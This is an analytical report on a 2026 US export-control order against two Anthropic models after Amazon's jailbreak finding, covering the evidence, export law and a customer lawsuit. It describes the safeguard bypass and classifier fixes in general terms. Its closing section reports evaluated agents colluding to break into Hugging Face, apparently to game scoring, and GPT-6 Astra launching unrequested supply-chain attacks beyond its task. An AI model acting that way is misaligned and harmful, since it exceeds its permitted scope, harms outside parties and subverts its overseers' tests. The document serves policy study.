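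The government said it acted against only one company because other models fell below the capability level Mythos had reached. An official told Axios that any future model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. On this view, a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards was more dangerous than a large one in a weaker model's because it could expose stronger abilities. The argument is coherent, but it depends on the gap actually giving access to those abilities.

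Critics suspected another motive. The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic as a supplier earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as further proof that he had been right. Sacks denied that the two actions were connected. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who thought some restrictions on model exports might be justified, questioned whether objective security concerns had motivated this one.

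### What the jailbreak evidence supports

Amazon has not published its report. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, appears to be the only outside expert who had read it when the dispute began. Anthropic gave her the copy, but she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* reports that Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model on open-source code with known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. This is a sensible design because the researchers can check the answers. But the test does not show a model finding unknown flaws in important software, which is what had made Mythos Preview so alarming.

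Moussouris concluded that the behaviour was ordinary defensive work and should never have led to an export control. She argued that a model unable to help with it would be worse at repairing software, and that people could get the same help from foreign and open-weight models. She assessed the report but does not claim to have rerun the tests.

Anthropic did run comparisons. Its 12 June statement had mentioned only a small number of minor, known vulnerabilities, while its account of 30 June also disclosed the code demonstrating an attack. The company reported these results:

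| What Fable 5 produced in Amazon's tests | Other models that could do the same, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Identification of the vulnerabilities | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, among others |
| Code demonstrating an attack on one vulnerability | All eight models named: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8; GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5; Kimi K2.7 |

If the results are right, this particular output gave an attacker nothing they could not already get from models on sale or from the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which was free to download. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding and did not publish success rates or the number of attempts. But anyone with Amazon's report and access to these models could check the claim, which makes it more credible than an assurance alone.

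The comparison doesn't show whether the same bypass would have worked on harder problems. Amazon may have stopped at easy targets because the technique failed on harder ones or because the easy ones were enough to prove its point. One way to find out would be to try the bypass on Fable 5, with its safeguards on, using attack tasks that the underlying model can complete with its safeguards off and GPT-5.5 cannot. No one has published a test like this. A high success rate would support Sacks's talk of a cyber weapon, and a rate near zero would support Anthropic's statement that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models.

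No one has published an independent replication of Amazon's work. Dozens of security practitioners signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and CyberScoop reports that they claimed other commercial and open models could reproduce the results. They added that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris says the signatories had not read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence about AI hacking tools in general than about the jailbreak.

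Anthropic later proposed a scale for judging jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort it takes to turn the result into a real attack
- how easily other people could discover or obtain the technique.

Amazon's finding would score low on the first if Anthropic's comparison is sound. The known evidence covers too few tasks to judge the second with confidence. Moussouris' description of several manual steps suggests a low score on the third, at least for the code in the report. The fourth is hard to judge because the other companies that called officials may have found something similar themselves, or may only have heard Amazon's news.

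### The claim of Chinese access

If a hostile foreign group had already used the models, the order would have had more relevant evidence behind it. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one person familiar with the matter in reporting that officials suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. The article does not name the group or explain how it might have gained access or why the White House suspected it. It also treats the Mythos released in April and the model restricted in June as the same model, so the suspected access may have been to Mythos Preview rather than Mythos 5.

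The claim of Chinese access remains unproven. An Anthropic spokesperson told Albergotti that the White House did not raise it during the conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls. Officials may have been protecting an intelligence source, but they could not expect Anthropic to close an account or repair a leak that they had not told the company about.

### CAISI's part

CAISI had the access and expertise to settle much of this dispute, and it had apparently tested the model days before the decision, but Transformer describes CAISI's role in the decision as peripheral. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical abilities, and he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials on the Monday after the White House first responded.

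In July, however, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of the model's spread (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether BIS had carried out its own analysis, he said that another part of the Commerce Department was responsible for that, and named CAISI. He did not say what CAISI had found.

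If Transformer is right that CAISI played only a minor role, the evaluation Kessler meant was either someone else's work or a judgement officials made without relying much on tests. He may also have meant CAISI's general assessments of advanced models. None of these would be a documented finding that the jailbreak exposed dangerous new abilities.

The only public description of CAISI's conclusions comes from Anthropic, the company under restriction. Anthropic wrote that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI reached that view of the old safeguards before 12 June, the government acted against its own testers' assessment, but Anthropic gave no dates. Even strong safeguards could be inadequate for an unusually dangerous model.

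CAISI could not easily confirm or correct any of this in public because officials had told it to pause its reports. News of the pause broke in the week of Fable 5's launch, when Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the Wall Street Journal's report. Outsiders would have learned more from a one-page summary of what CAISI had tested, and when, than from the two weeks of anonymous briefings that followed.

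### The terms on which access returned

Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington by Sunday 14 June, but talks had stalled by Tuesday. According to Herrera and Nolan, the press reported that officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts say no known method can achieve this for any current model, so requiring it would have kept Fable 5 off the market indefinitely.

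Treasury Secretary Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, according to Transformer. Bessent had heard Amazon's warning before the order and later helped to end the restrictions, although Commerce held the legal power.

The Commerce Department first eased the order in a letter of 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter's main terms. Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign staff. Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated the risk of diversion, meaning the model reaching anyone other than the approved users, and found appropriate safeguards in place. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained under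 the original restrictions.

The government therefore first released the version with fewer safeguards. That makes sense if its main concern was who could use the model, because it could vet a short list of organisations but not the public. It fits less well with the jailbreak as the reason for restricting Mythos 5. Partners with access to Mythos 5 already had abilities that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block, so bypassing those safeguards gave them nothing new. The case for including Mythos 5 must have depended on other worries, such as the earlier dispute over Glasswing's membership.

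The letter also solved the nationality problem for the listed organisations by covering their foreign employees, but some of Glasswing's overseas partners still had to wait.

According to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote on 30 June that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model. Fable 5 returned the next day. In a public post quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick said the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. A week later, a White House official insisted that GPT-5.6 had not needed such permission.

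Anthropic's main technical change was the new classifier, which the company said blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It also said Fable 5 would pass blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not publish the number of trials. If 1% of attempts still succeeded and each was independent, somebody who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). However, Anthropic said the answers that got through might not contain enough detail to help an attacker, and its monitoring might detect repeated attempts.

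The repair had at least part of the drawback that Moussouris had predicted. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company gave no rate for these mistakes, so outsiders cannot judge how much defensive work the government's demand made harder.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance national security capabilities and to their safeguards, and to report serious jailbreaks quickly. It offered dedicated staff and computing power for joint research. In the 26 June letter, Lutnick mentioned a commitment to work on "protocols and standards" for the models, but neither side has published an agreement that makes the promises binding. After the licence requirement ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government before giving Mythos 5 to more Glasswing partners.

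### From test to order in three days

All six steps from a test to a reviewed order took place in some form, but officials and companies carried out most of them privately.

| Step | What happened | What was private or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Amazon tested Fable 5, and CAISI apparently tested the model separately | Methods and results of both |
| Finding | Amazon wrote a report | Publication, and any independent repetition |
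| Transfer | Company executives called senior officials | A formal channel to BIS |
| Determination | Lutnick decided to require licences | Supporting facts, and a review by other departments |
| Order | Commerce sent a letter that took effect at once | Public notice, until Bloomberg published the letter |
| Review | Commerce narrowed the order after two weeks and lifted it four days later | An open process for Anthropic to contest the evidence |

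The weakest step in the process was the one from the finding to the determination. Kessler told the House committee that the order did not go through interagency review and did not need to, because "is informed" letters follow a different process from licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy Departments help to review. The letters are meant to allow fast action, but a few hours would have been enough to ask CAISI whether GPT-5.5 could produce the same results as Amazon's report. If it could, much of the case for urgency would have been gone.

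Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that the administration had earlier dropped President Biden's scheme for collecting developers' red-team results. That scheme probably would not have helped here, because it covered developers' own tests, and its proposed quarterly timetable would have been far too slow for a flaw that someone else found two days after launch. A standing arrangement for outside researchers to send jailbreaks to CAISI, with a duty to tell the developer, would have suited this case better.

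No court appears to have ruled on the order before Commerce lifted it. At the July hearing, Kessler said he expected more rules on model releases, but also told members that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to use if they did not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order.

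## Whether export control law supported the June order

Export control law gave the Commerce Department a fairly good basis for controlling the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but a much weaker one for stopping every foreigner from sending prompts to models that never left Anthropic's servers. The order might still have survived a lawsuit, because Congress has left courts little room to review export controls.

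The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which BIS applies through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to Akin Gump, ECRA mostly wrote BIS's long-standing policies into permanent law but also created a process for identifying new technologies that need controls. In his letter of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick cited a regulation on foreign military intelligence (15 CFR 744.22) and ECRA's provision on interim controls for emerging technology (50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1)).

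### How an "is informed" letter works

Exporters normally work out for themselves whether they need a licence, by looking up their product on the Commerce Control List and checking the destination, the buyer and the intended use. BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it directly that certain transactions now need a licence. The clauses that allow this use similar wording. For certain cameras, for instance, the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) lets BIS inform an exporter "individually by specific notice" that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion.

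Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letters typically concern specific buyers that may be involved in weapons of mass destruction, and a broader public rule often follows. Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

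BIS can skip public notice because ECRA exempts its work from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how agencies make rules and how courts review them. The exemption, in section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, covers both public comment and ordinary judicial review. Section 4813(a)(15) directs Commerce to maintain a process for telling people individually that they need a licence. The National Academies noted that the Export Administration Act of 1979 already shielded Commerce's decisions from APA review, alone among the major export control statutes. A practical reason for skipping public notice is that buyers who read about a coming restriction can stock up before it begins.

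The President must still notify two congressional committees before amending the EAR. A letter to one company does not amend the EAR, so it avoids even that check. S&P Global reported that Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

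A company that receives a letter can apply for a licence through BIS's online portal. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* says the licence requirement lasts until BIS revises or withdraws it. Anthropic looked unlikely to get a licence because BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a "presumption of denial". Lutnick eventually restored access by changing the requirement itself.

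Companies also have good reason to avoid conduct that a letter might prohibit. In a case brought by Federal Express, the D.C. Circuit (2022) agreed with Commerce that the department can hold a company strictly liable for aiding and abetting an export violation, even if the company did not know about the violation.

### The military-intelligence rule

To trigger section 744.22 of the EAR (*Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers*), BIS must find an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military-intelligence end use or end user in a listed country. The listed countries are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus a group that includes Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria.

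A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed forces or national guard, such as Russia's GRU or the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. Other government intelligence agencies fall under a different section. A military-intelligence end use must involve work on military equipment, such as developing, operating or repairing it, in support of one of these organisations. The government did not need to rely on the end-use definition, which does not fit a chatbot well, because a risk that the GRU would get the model for any purpose would be enough.

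The government's best argument for a worldwide order relies on the word "diversion". A GRU officer who wanted Fable 5 might pose as a software developer in Germany, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check. On this view, every foreign account carries some risk of diversion, and the regulation lets BIS act on that risk without proving that any particular customer is a front.

But the officer could just as easily pose as an American, and the order did not restrict Americans. The regulation also refers to "specific exports, reexports, or transfers", which describes a named buyer or a type of shipment much better than all foreign nationals. The order cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while it was evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). A British government laboratory seems an unlikely route to Chinese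 military intelligence. A letter that covered the listed countries and required better checks on suspicious accounts would have fitted the regulation's text more closely.

A capability evaluation can help establish only part of this trigger. Evidence that a model can break into networks suggests that the damage would be serious if a hostile intelligence service got it, which bears on whether a risk is unacceptable. Evidence of a jailbreak suggests that such a service could get more from the public version than Anthropic intended. Neither kind of evidence shows how likely the GRU is to try to use a model this way, or whether it could succeed. The unproven report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos was relevant to such questions, but according to the essay in the Harvard Law Review, Lutnick did not explain in his letter which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

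In a letter on 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick for the factual basis of the finding and the technical evaluations behind it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether Commerce had tested every developer's models against the same standard. They wanted answers by 26 June, but Commerce does not appear to have published any.

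Another BIS rule might have suited a hosted model better. *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021), which introduced the military-intelligence controls, also restricted what "U.S. persons" may do to support military-intelligence organisations. Because this restriction applies to a person's activities, BIS would have had less need to show that an item had left the country. But it covers only support for particular foreign activities and organisations, so BIS could have used it to forbid serving the GRU but not a hospital in France.

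### Interim controls on emerging technology

The order probably fits the emerging-technology provision, which has a different trigger, less well. Section 4817 of the U.S. Code requires the President to lead a "regular, ongoing interagency process" to identify technologies essential to national security. Subsection (b)(1) then requires Commerce to control the technologies identified through that process, and expressly allows Commerce to do so at first by informing a person that an export needs a licence.

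A letter is therefore a permissible kind of interim control, but only for technology that has already been identified. No public record shows that the agencies had identified Fable 5, Mythos 5 or advanced AI models in general. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said that "is informed" letters need no interagency review. That is a good answer under section 744.22, but section 4817 lets Commerce control only technologies identified through the interagency process. The four House members asked whether Commerce had gone through that process, including its public notice. The APA exemption would not excuse Commerce from the process, because ECRA itself requires it.

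The government could reply that interim controls exist for urgent dangers. Fable 5 was three days old, so no committee could have considered it by name. The agencies might also have identified a broader category of AI technology in a classified document. But if Commerce can impose an interim control on anything it considers urgent, the requirement to identify a technology no longer limits its power.

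BIS no longer labels each technology "emerging" or "foundational", because sorting them had sometimes delayed controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies*. It calls them all "Section 1758" technologies, after the section's original number in the Act, but the agencies still have to identify the technology.

Staff in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) Emerging Technology Division assess how mature a technology is, whether the United States leads in it and whether foreign buyers can get it elsewhere, according to the division's page. Foreign availability mattered a great deal in June because Anthropic claimed that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. But when members asked Kessler about BIS's own analysis, he pointed to CAISI and did not mention the division.

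Commerce's annual report to Congress, due by 31 December 2026, may show whether an identification took place. It will cover the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, which included the June order, and must include any technologies Commerce identified under section 4817 and how it controlled them. If the report names no AI technology, Lutnick's reliance on subsection (b)(1) will be difficult to defend.

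### What the order controlled

According to Heal Security, the letter required a licence for sending or taking "the model" out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, or releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. The scope of this requirement depends on what "the model" means. Rozenshtein distinguishes the weights, the dangerous content a model can produce, and any access to the running model.

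| Possible controlled item | What an ordinary user receives | Whom a control would cover | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nothing, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers | Foreign employees who handle them, and anyone who gets a copy | It does not affect customers |
| Outputs | Text and code | Foreigners who receive controlled information | Most answers contain none |
| Access | The ability to send prompts | Every foreign user | The EAR mainly control items, not services |

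Rozenshtein thinks export control law applies most clearly to the weights. If an Anthropic engineer with Indian citizenship copies the weights in San Francisco, the company has given a foreign national the technology itself. The Harvard Law Review essay agrees that access to weights is probably a release. This conclusion is still somewhat uncertain, because the rule on releases inside the country covers "technology" and source code (the instructions that programmers write and read) but not object code (the version that a computer runs). Weights resemble object code in that a machine uses them and a person cannot read them.

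On a literal reading, Anthropic could perhaps have kept its ordinary service running and denied its foreign staff access to the weights. Few companies would have tried that after officials demanded the removal of both models and threatened prosecution. The vague wording helped the government, because Anthropic had to act on the broadest plausible meaning before anybody could argue for a narrower one.

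### Whether an answer is a "release"

When a French researcher in Boston asks Fable 5 to check some code, nothing leaves the country, so the order can cover her use only through the deemed export rule. Under section 734.13(b) of the EAR, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Anthropic is therefore exporting to France only if the model is technology or source code and her use of it counts as a release.

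The Harvard Law Review essay argues that using a model does not count as a release of its technology. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that "potential access" to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. BIS has also classified cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. A foreign researcher in Boston who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. If that is not a release, Commerce had no authority over foreign users inside the United States.

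Commerce does not need the deemed export rule for a Canadian programmer in Toronto, because the model's answer crosses the border to reach him. The model itself stays in an American data centre, so Anthropic has not sent or taken it anywhere in the ordinary sense. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes this as exporting access to a capability without possession of the technology.

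In distillation, a rival trains an imitation on a model's answers. Anthropic has itself warned that DeepSeek and other foreign developers do this. If enough access lets a competitor rebuild much of what the model can do, Commerce could argue that giving access amounts to a slow release of the underlying technology.

The essay answers that the EAR already deal with a similar problem. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, yet BIS does not treat giving a foreigner object code as a deemed export. The essay argues that giving a foreigner access to a chatbot should likewise not count as a deemed export just because laborious extraction is possible.

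This comparison is strong but imperfect, because a distiller can get similar behaviour without recovering the original weights, which may be much easier than reconstructing source code. But distillation takes a great many queries. The risk of distillation might justify restricting customers who send millions of prompts or have links to a rival developer, but it does very little to justify cutting off the researcher in Boston.

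Commerce's later letters suggest it considered access an export. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for "deemed exports and reexports" of Mythos 5 to approved organisations and their foreign employees. Those organisations were presumably getting access to the model, not copies of its weights. His letter of 30 June, quoted by Cybersecurity News, used similar language. This is some evidence of the department's interpretation, but a lawyer lifting a restriction will naturally use the broadest terms available to avoid leaving part of it in place.

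If access were a release, Fable 5 could also fall outside the EAR, which exclude software that is already widely disseminated. The essay says Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exclusion. If the model means the weights, the exclusion seems not to apply, because Anthropic never published them. But if every customer who sends a prompt receives the technology, Anthropic had arguably disseminated it to the public three days before the order. The same argument would not work for Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

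### Outputs as technology

Rozenshtein's other theory avoids the dispute about release. The EAR define technology as "information necessary" for, among other things, developing or using items that the regulations cover. These items include software and equipment for conducting cyberattacks. If Fable 5 explains how to build such software, the explanation might itself be technology, and Anthropic certainly releases the explanation by sending it to the user.

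The theory is attractive because it focuses on what reaches the customer. It would cover a working attack on a bank's network but not a recipe or a history essay. It also gives capability evaluations a clear role, since testers could measure how often a model produces controlled information with its safeguards on.

The Harvard Law Review essay objects that the order named the models but did not mention individual outputs or specify any controlled item that the outputs would help someone develop. It also argues that the answers to future prompts do not exist yet, so a ban on access would again rest on potential access, which BIS has said is not a release.

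Rozenshtein does not claim that the theory supports the whole order. In his view, the government could justify a ban on all foreign access only as a preventive measure, on the grounds that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop the dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards could. If they blocked nearly everything of concern, the government could have required Anthropic to maintain them. If anyone could bypass them, suspending access would be easier to defend as the only reliable way to prevent illegal exports.

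The known facts about Amazon's results give the government little support under this theory. A description of a flaw is useful to an attacker, but the software's owner also needs it to repair the flaw. If several other models can produce the description, it may not be "necessary" for an attack.

### Findings about chemical and biological weapons

A chemical or biological finding would fit the regulations better. *Control Policy End User and End Use Based*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), shows that Part 744 has separate sections on nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological weapons activities. The chemical and biological weapons section applies worldwide, so BIS would not have to connect the risk to a listed country's intelligence service. BIS has usually based "is informed" letters on this kind of concern.

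Suppose testers found that a model with its safeguards on gave accurate instructions for producing a toxin on the Commerce Control List. The instructions would be information for producing that toxin, which would provide the specific link between an answer and a controlled product that the June order lacked. A specialist could also judge whether the instructions went beyond published papers, which matters because the EAR generally do not control published information, even when it is dangerous.

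BIS would still have to show an unacceptable risk that somebody would use the export in a weapons programme. An uplift trial in which students performed better with the model would be relevant but incomplete evidence, because it would not show who was likely to ask the model for that help. Any order that covered the entire model would also still face the problem of release. BIS could more easily defend a narrower order that required a licence before the developer gave foreign users a version without biological safeguards, but did not restrict ordinary access.

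Cyber findings differ from biological ones only in degree. Biology students also need help with dangerous organisms, and some cyber outputs, such as a complete tool for disabling a power station, have few innocent uses. But the most alarming ability reported in 2026 was finding flaws in widely used software, and attackers and defenders want almost exactly the same information about those flaws.

### The withdrawn control on weights

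The government briefly had a more explicit rule. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of some advanced models on the Commerce Control List under the classification 4E091. It covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's reporting scheme. The E in 4E091 stands for technology, and software has a D, so BIS had evidently decided that weights are technology. The rule also limited exports of advanced chips by country.

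In May 2025, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security. The Harvard Law Review essay treats the entry as gone, while Reddie described it in June 2026 as not currently enforced. Either way, Lutnick did not rely on it.

BIS could still restrict the weights through a letter despite the missing entry, because section 744.22 applies to any item subject to the EAR, whether or not it is on the list. Even if the Diffusion Rule had been in force, it would have controlled transfers of weights, which Anthropic's customers never received. The missing entry did more damage to the government's consistency than to its legal position. The Commerce Department had dismissed a published rule with defined thresholds as too burdensome, and thirteen months later it imposed a stricter requirement on one company without announcing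 any threshold.

### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely, but it does not appear to have become law. Rozenshtein says the House saw a need for it because export controls have not traditionally covered foreign access to online software. The bill therefore looks like good evidence that existing law does not cover access to a hosted model.

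A court might give that evidence very little weight. In 2021 a Chinese textile company, Changji Esquel, challenged Commerce's decision to put it on the Entity List, a list of foreign parties that generally may not receive American exports. Commerce had accused it of using forced labour. The company pointed to a pending bill that would have added serious human rights abuses to one of ECRA's lists of reasons for controls, and argued that the bill would be pointless if Commerce already had the power. Judge Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022), rejected the argument. He reasoned that Congress may pass a law to settle a dispute about an existing power, and that a bill that has not been enacted imposes no legal limit.

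The same reasoning would apply to remote access. Members of the House may have thought BIS lacked the power, or may only have wanted to remove doubt. The bill is more useful as a guide to what a clear law would look like than as proof of what current law forbids.

### What a court can review

ECRA's exemption from the APA removes the claims that normally work best against a hasty decision. A company usually cannot ask a court to strike down an export control as "arbitrary and capricious", the APA's term for a decision without adequate reasons. *Contrary to National Security*, a law journal article about the Entity List, suggests that Federal Express might have had more success under that standard than in its 2022 case.

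A challenger could still claim that the agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers. In the Esquel decision, the D.C. Circuit required a challenger to show that the agency had plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific statutory prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". An ordinary mistake in interpreting the law is not enough. Katsas, who wrote that decision and the September 2026 opinion upholding the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, repeated an earlier description of such a claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football.

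The textile company lost despite a respectable argument. ECRA tells Commerce to list foreign parties that threaten national security and foreign policy, and the purposes it refers to do not mention human rights. Katsas relied on a catch-all clause that lets Commerce take any other necessary action the law does not prohibit. He also gave the government extra deference because the case concerned foreign affairs and national security.

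The court also doubted that an agency's violation of its own regulations can ever support a claim of this kind. This is a particular problem for critics of the June order, whose strongest arguments concern regulations: the meaning of "release", the exclusion of object code, BIS's explanation of its 2016 rule and the list of countries in section 744.22. A judge in Washington could therefore agree with all of these arguments and still rule for the government.

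Arguments from the statute are more likely to succeed. One is that section 4817 requires the agencies to identify a technology before Commerce controls it. Another is that ECRA's definition of an export also refers to releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, although it says that exports "include" such releases, so other acts could count too. *Out of Control*, an article about the reach of American export rules, argues more generally that ECRA is "not a blank check" and requires controls imposed by the United States alone to be narrowly targeted. The June ban was not narrow, since it covered everyone without an American passport or residence permit, but a court might treat the narrow-targeting requirement as general policy rather than a specific prohibition.

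The Supreme Court has since told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Moloney (2025), in a comment on BIS, considers this rollback of agency power particularly worrying for agencies that rely on broad terms such as "national security". The ruling would probably help a challenger to the June order only a little, because the D.C. Circuit's test was already harder for challengers to meet than the old deference standard, and the court had separate reasons to defer on foreign affairs.

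Anthropic could also have challenged the June order on constitutional grounds. In August, Judge Lin found that the Pentagon's use of a different statute against the company was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley reported. Anthropic might have made a similar claim about the June order, because Commerce restricted only one developer and the Defense Secretary celebrated the order. The government would have answered that Amazon's warning gave it an independent reason to act, and that it lifted the order within three weeks. Anthropic could also have argued that a 90-minute deadline and an unexplained threat were not a fair process. A court might accept such a short deadline in a real emergency, but would probably expect the government to give its reasons soon afterwards.

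A company's choice of court could matter as much as its arguments. The D.C. Circuit's decisions bind federal trial judges in Washington but not those in California, where Anthropic has its headquarters and where Lin ruled in its favour.

A freedom of information request is a slower way to find out why BIS acted. Lawyers for a Chinese memory-chip maker requested records about the company in September 2023, and WorldECR (2025) reported in October 2025 that a federal judge had found BIS's reasons for withholding them inadequate. If getting the evidence behind the June order took a similar two years, both models would be off the market by then.

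### Legion's lawsuit

The only known lawsuit against the order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June 2026 (*Legion LegalTech v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). Lutnick was among the defendants, and Anthropic was not a party. Anthropic said it was "grateful to the administration" for trying to resolve the matter. That position is understandable, since the company would need approval from Lutnick's department to get its models back online.

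Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called "integral to building and operating its platform" (quoted in MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). The order applied directly to its Canadian programmers. Legion called the harm "existential", saying a small company could not catch up once competitors had moved ahead. It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continued.

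Legion's legal claims varied in strength. It alleged that the order exceeded both ECRA and IEEPA and violated the APA. The claim that a hosted model's answers are not a release raised the most important open question, but it depended heavily on BIS's regulations. The APA claim faced the exemption that had defeated similar claims before. To rely on IEEPA's Berman Amendment, Legion would first have had to persuade the judge that IEEPA's limits applied, because Lutnick had cited ECRA, which has no exemption for informational materials.

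Legion could probably have avoided the D.C. Circuit's precedents by suing in California, its home state. It would also have had to answer the argument that Anthropic, not the government, had cut off Legion's American staff. That argument seems weak, because the shutdown was a predictable response to an order that Anthropic could not obey any other way.

The government never publicly answered any of this. It had not responded by the day after the filing, and it normally has 60 days to answer a complaint. Commerce lifted the restrictions a week after Legion sued. Legion then voluntarily dropped its claims, as Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. No judge had ruled on whether access is an export, whether section 744.22 can cover the whole world or whether Commerce had followed section 4817.

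A future order that was equally brief would also be difficult to challenge. The government withdrew the June order after eighteen days, and courts rarely decide a new question of statutory interpretation that quickly. Once a restriction ends, judges usually dismiss the case as moot, unless the same plaintiff can reasonably expect to face the same restriction again. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, had sued partly because he feared the government could do the same to another developer, such as OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

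## Later findings and the bills for mandatory review, July to December 2026

Between July and September 2026, evidence of danger emerged that was much stronger than Amazon's report on Fable 5, all of it about OpenAI's models. There is no public sign that the government responded with a formal national security power. Officials relied on inquiries, voluntary commitments and guidance, while members of Congress drafted bills that would impose consequences for a bad test result.

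### Three findings about OpenAI's models

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber evaluation broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, which METR thought was mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation was scored. Some researchers object to calling the agents "rogue" because they were working towards a goal people had set, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

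On 1 September OpenAI rated its new model, GPT-6 Astra, at the Critical cyber level of its internal safety rules. It was the first OpenAI model to reach that level, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). The rating deserves some weight because, although a developer may like to advertise a powerful model, it also has good reasons to avoid a label that invites restrictions. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September and limited its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

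The third finding came from Britain's AISI on 28 September. It tested a pre-release version of Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack (one that reaches victims through software they rely on) against targets outside its task. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

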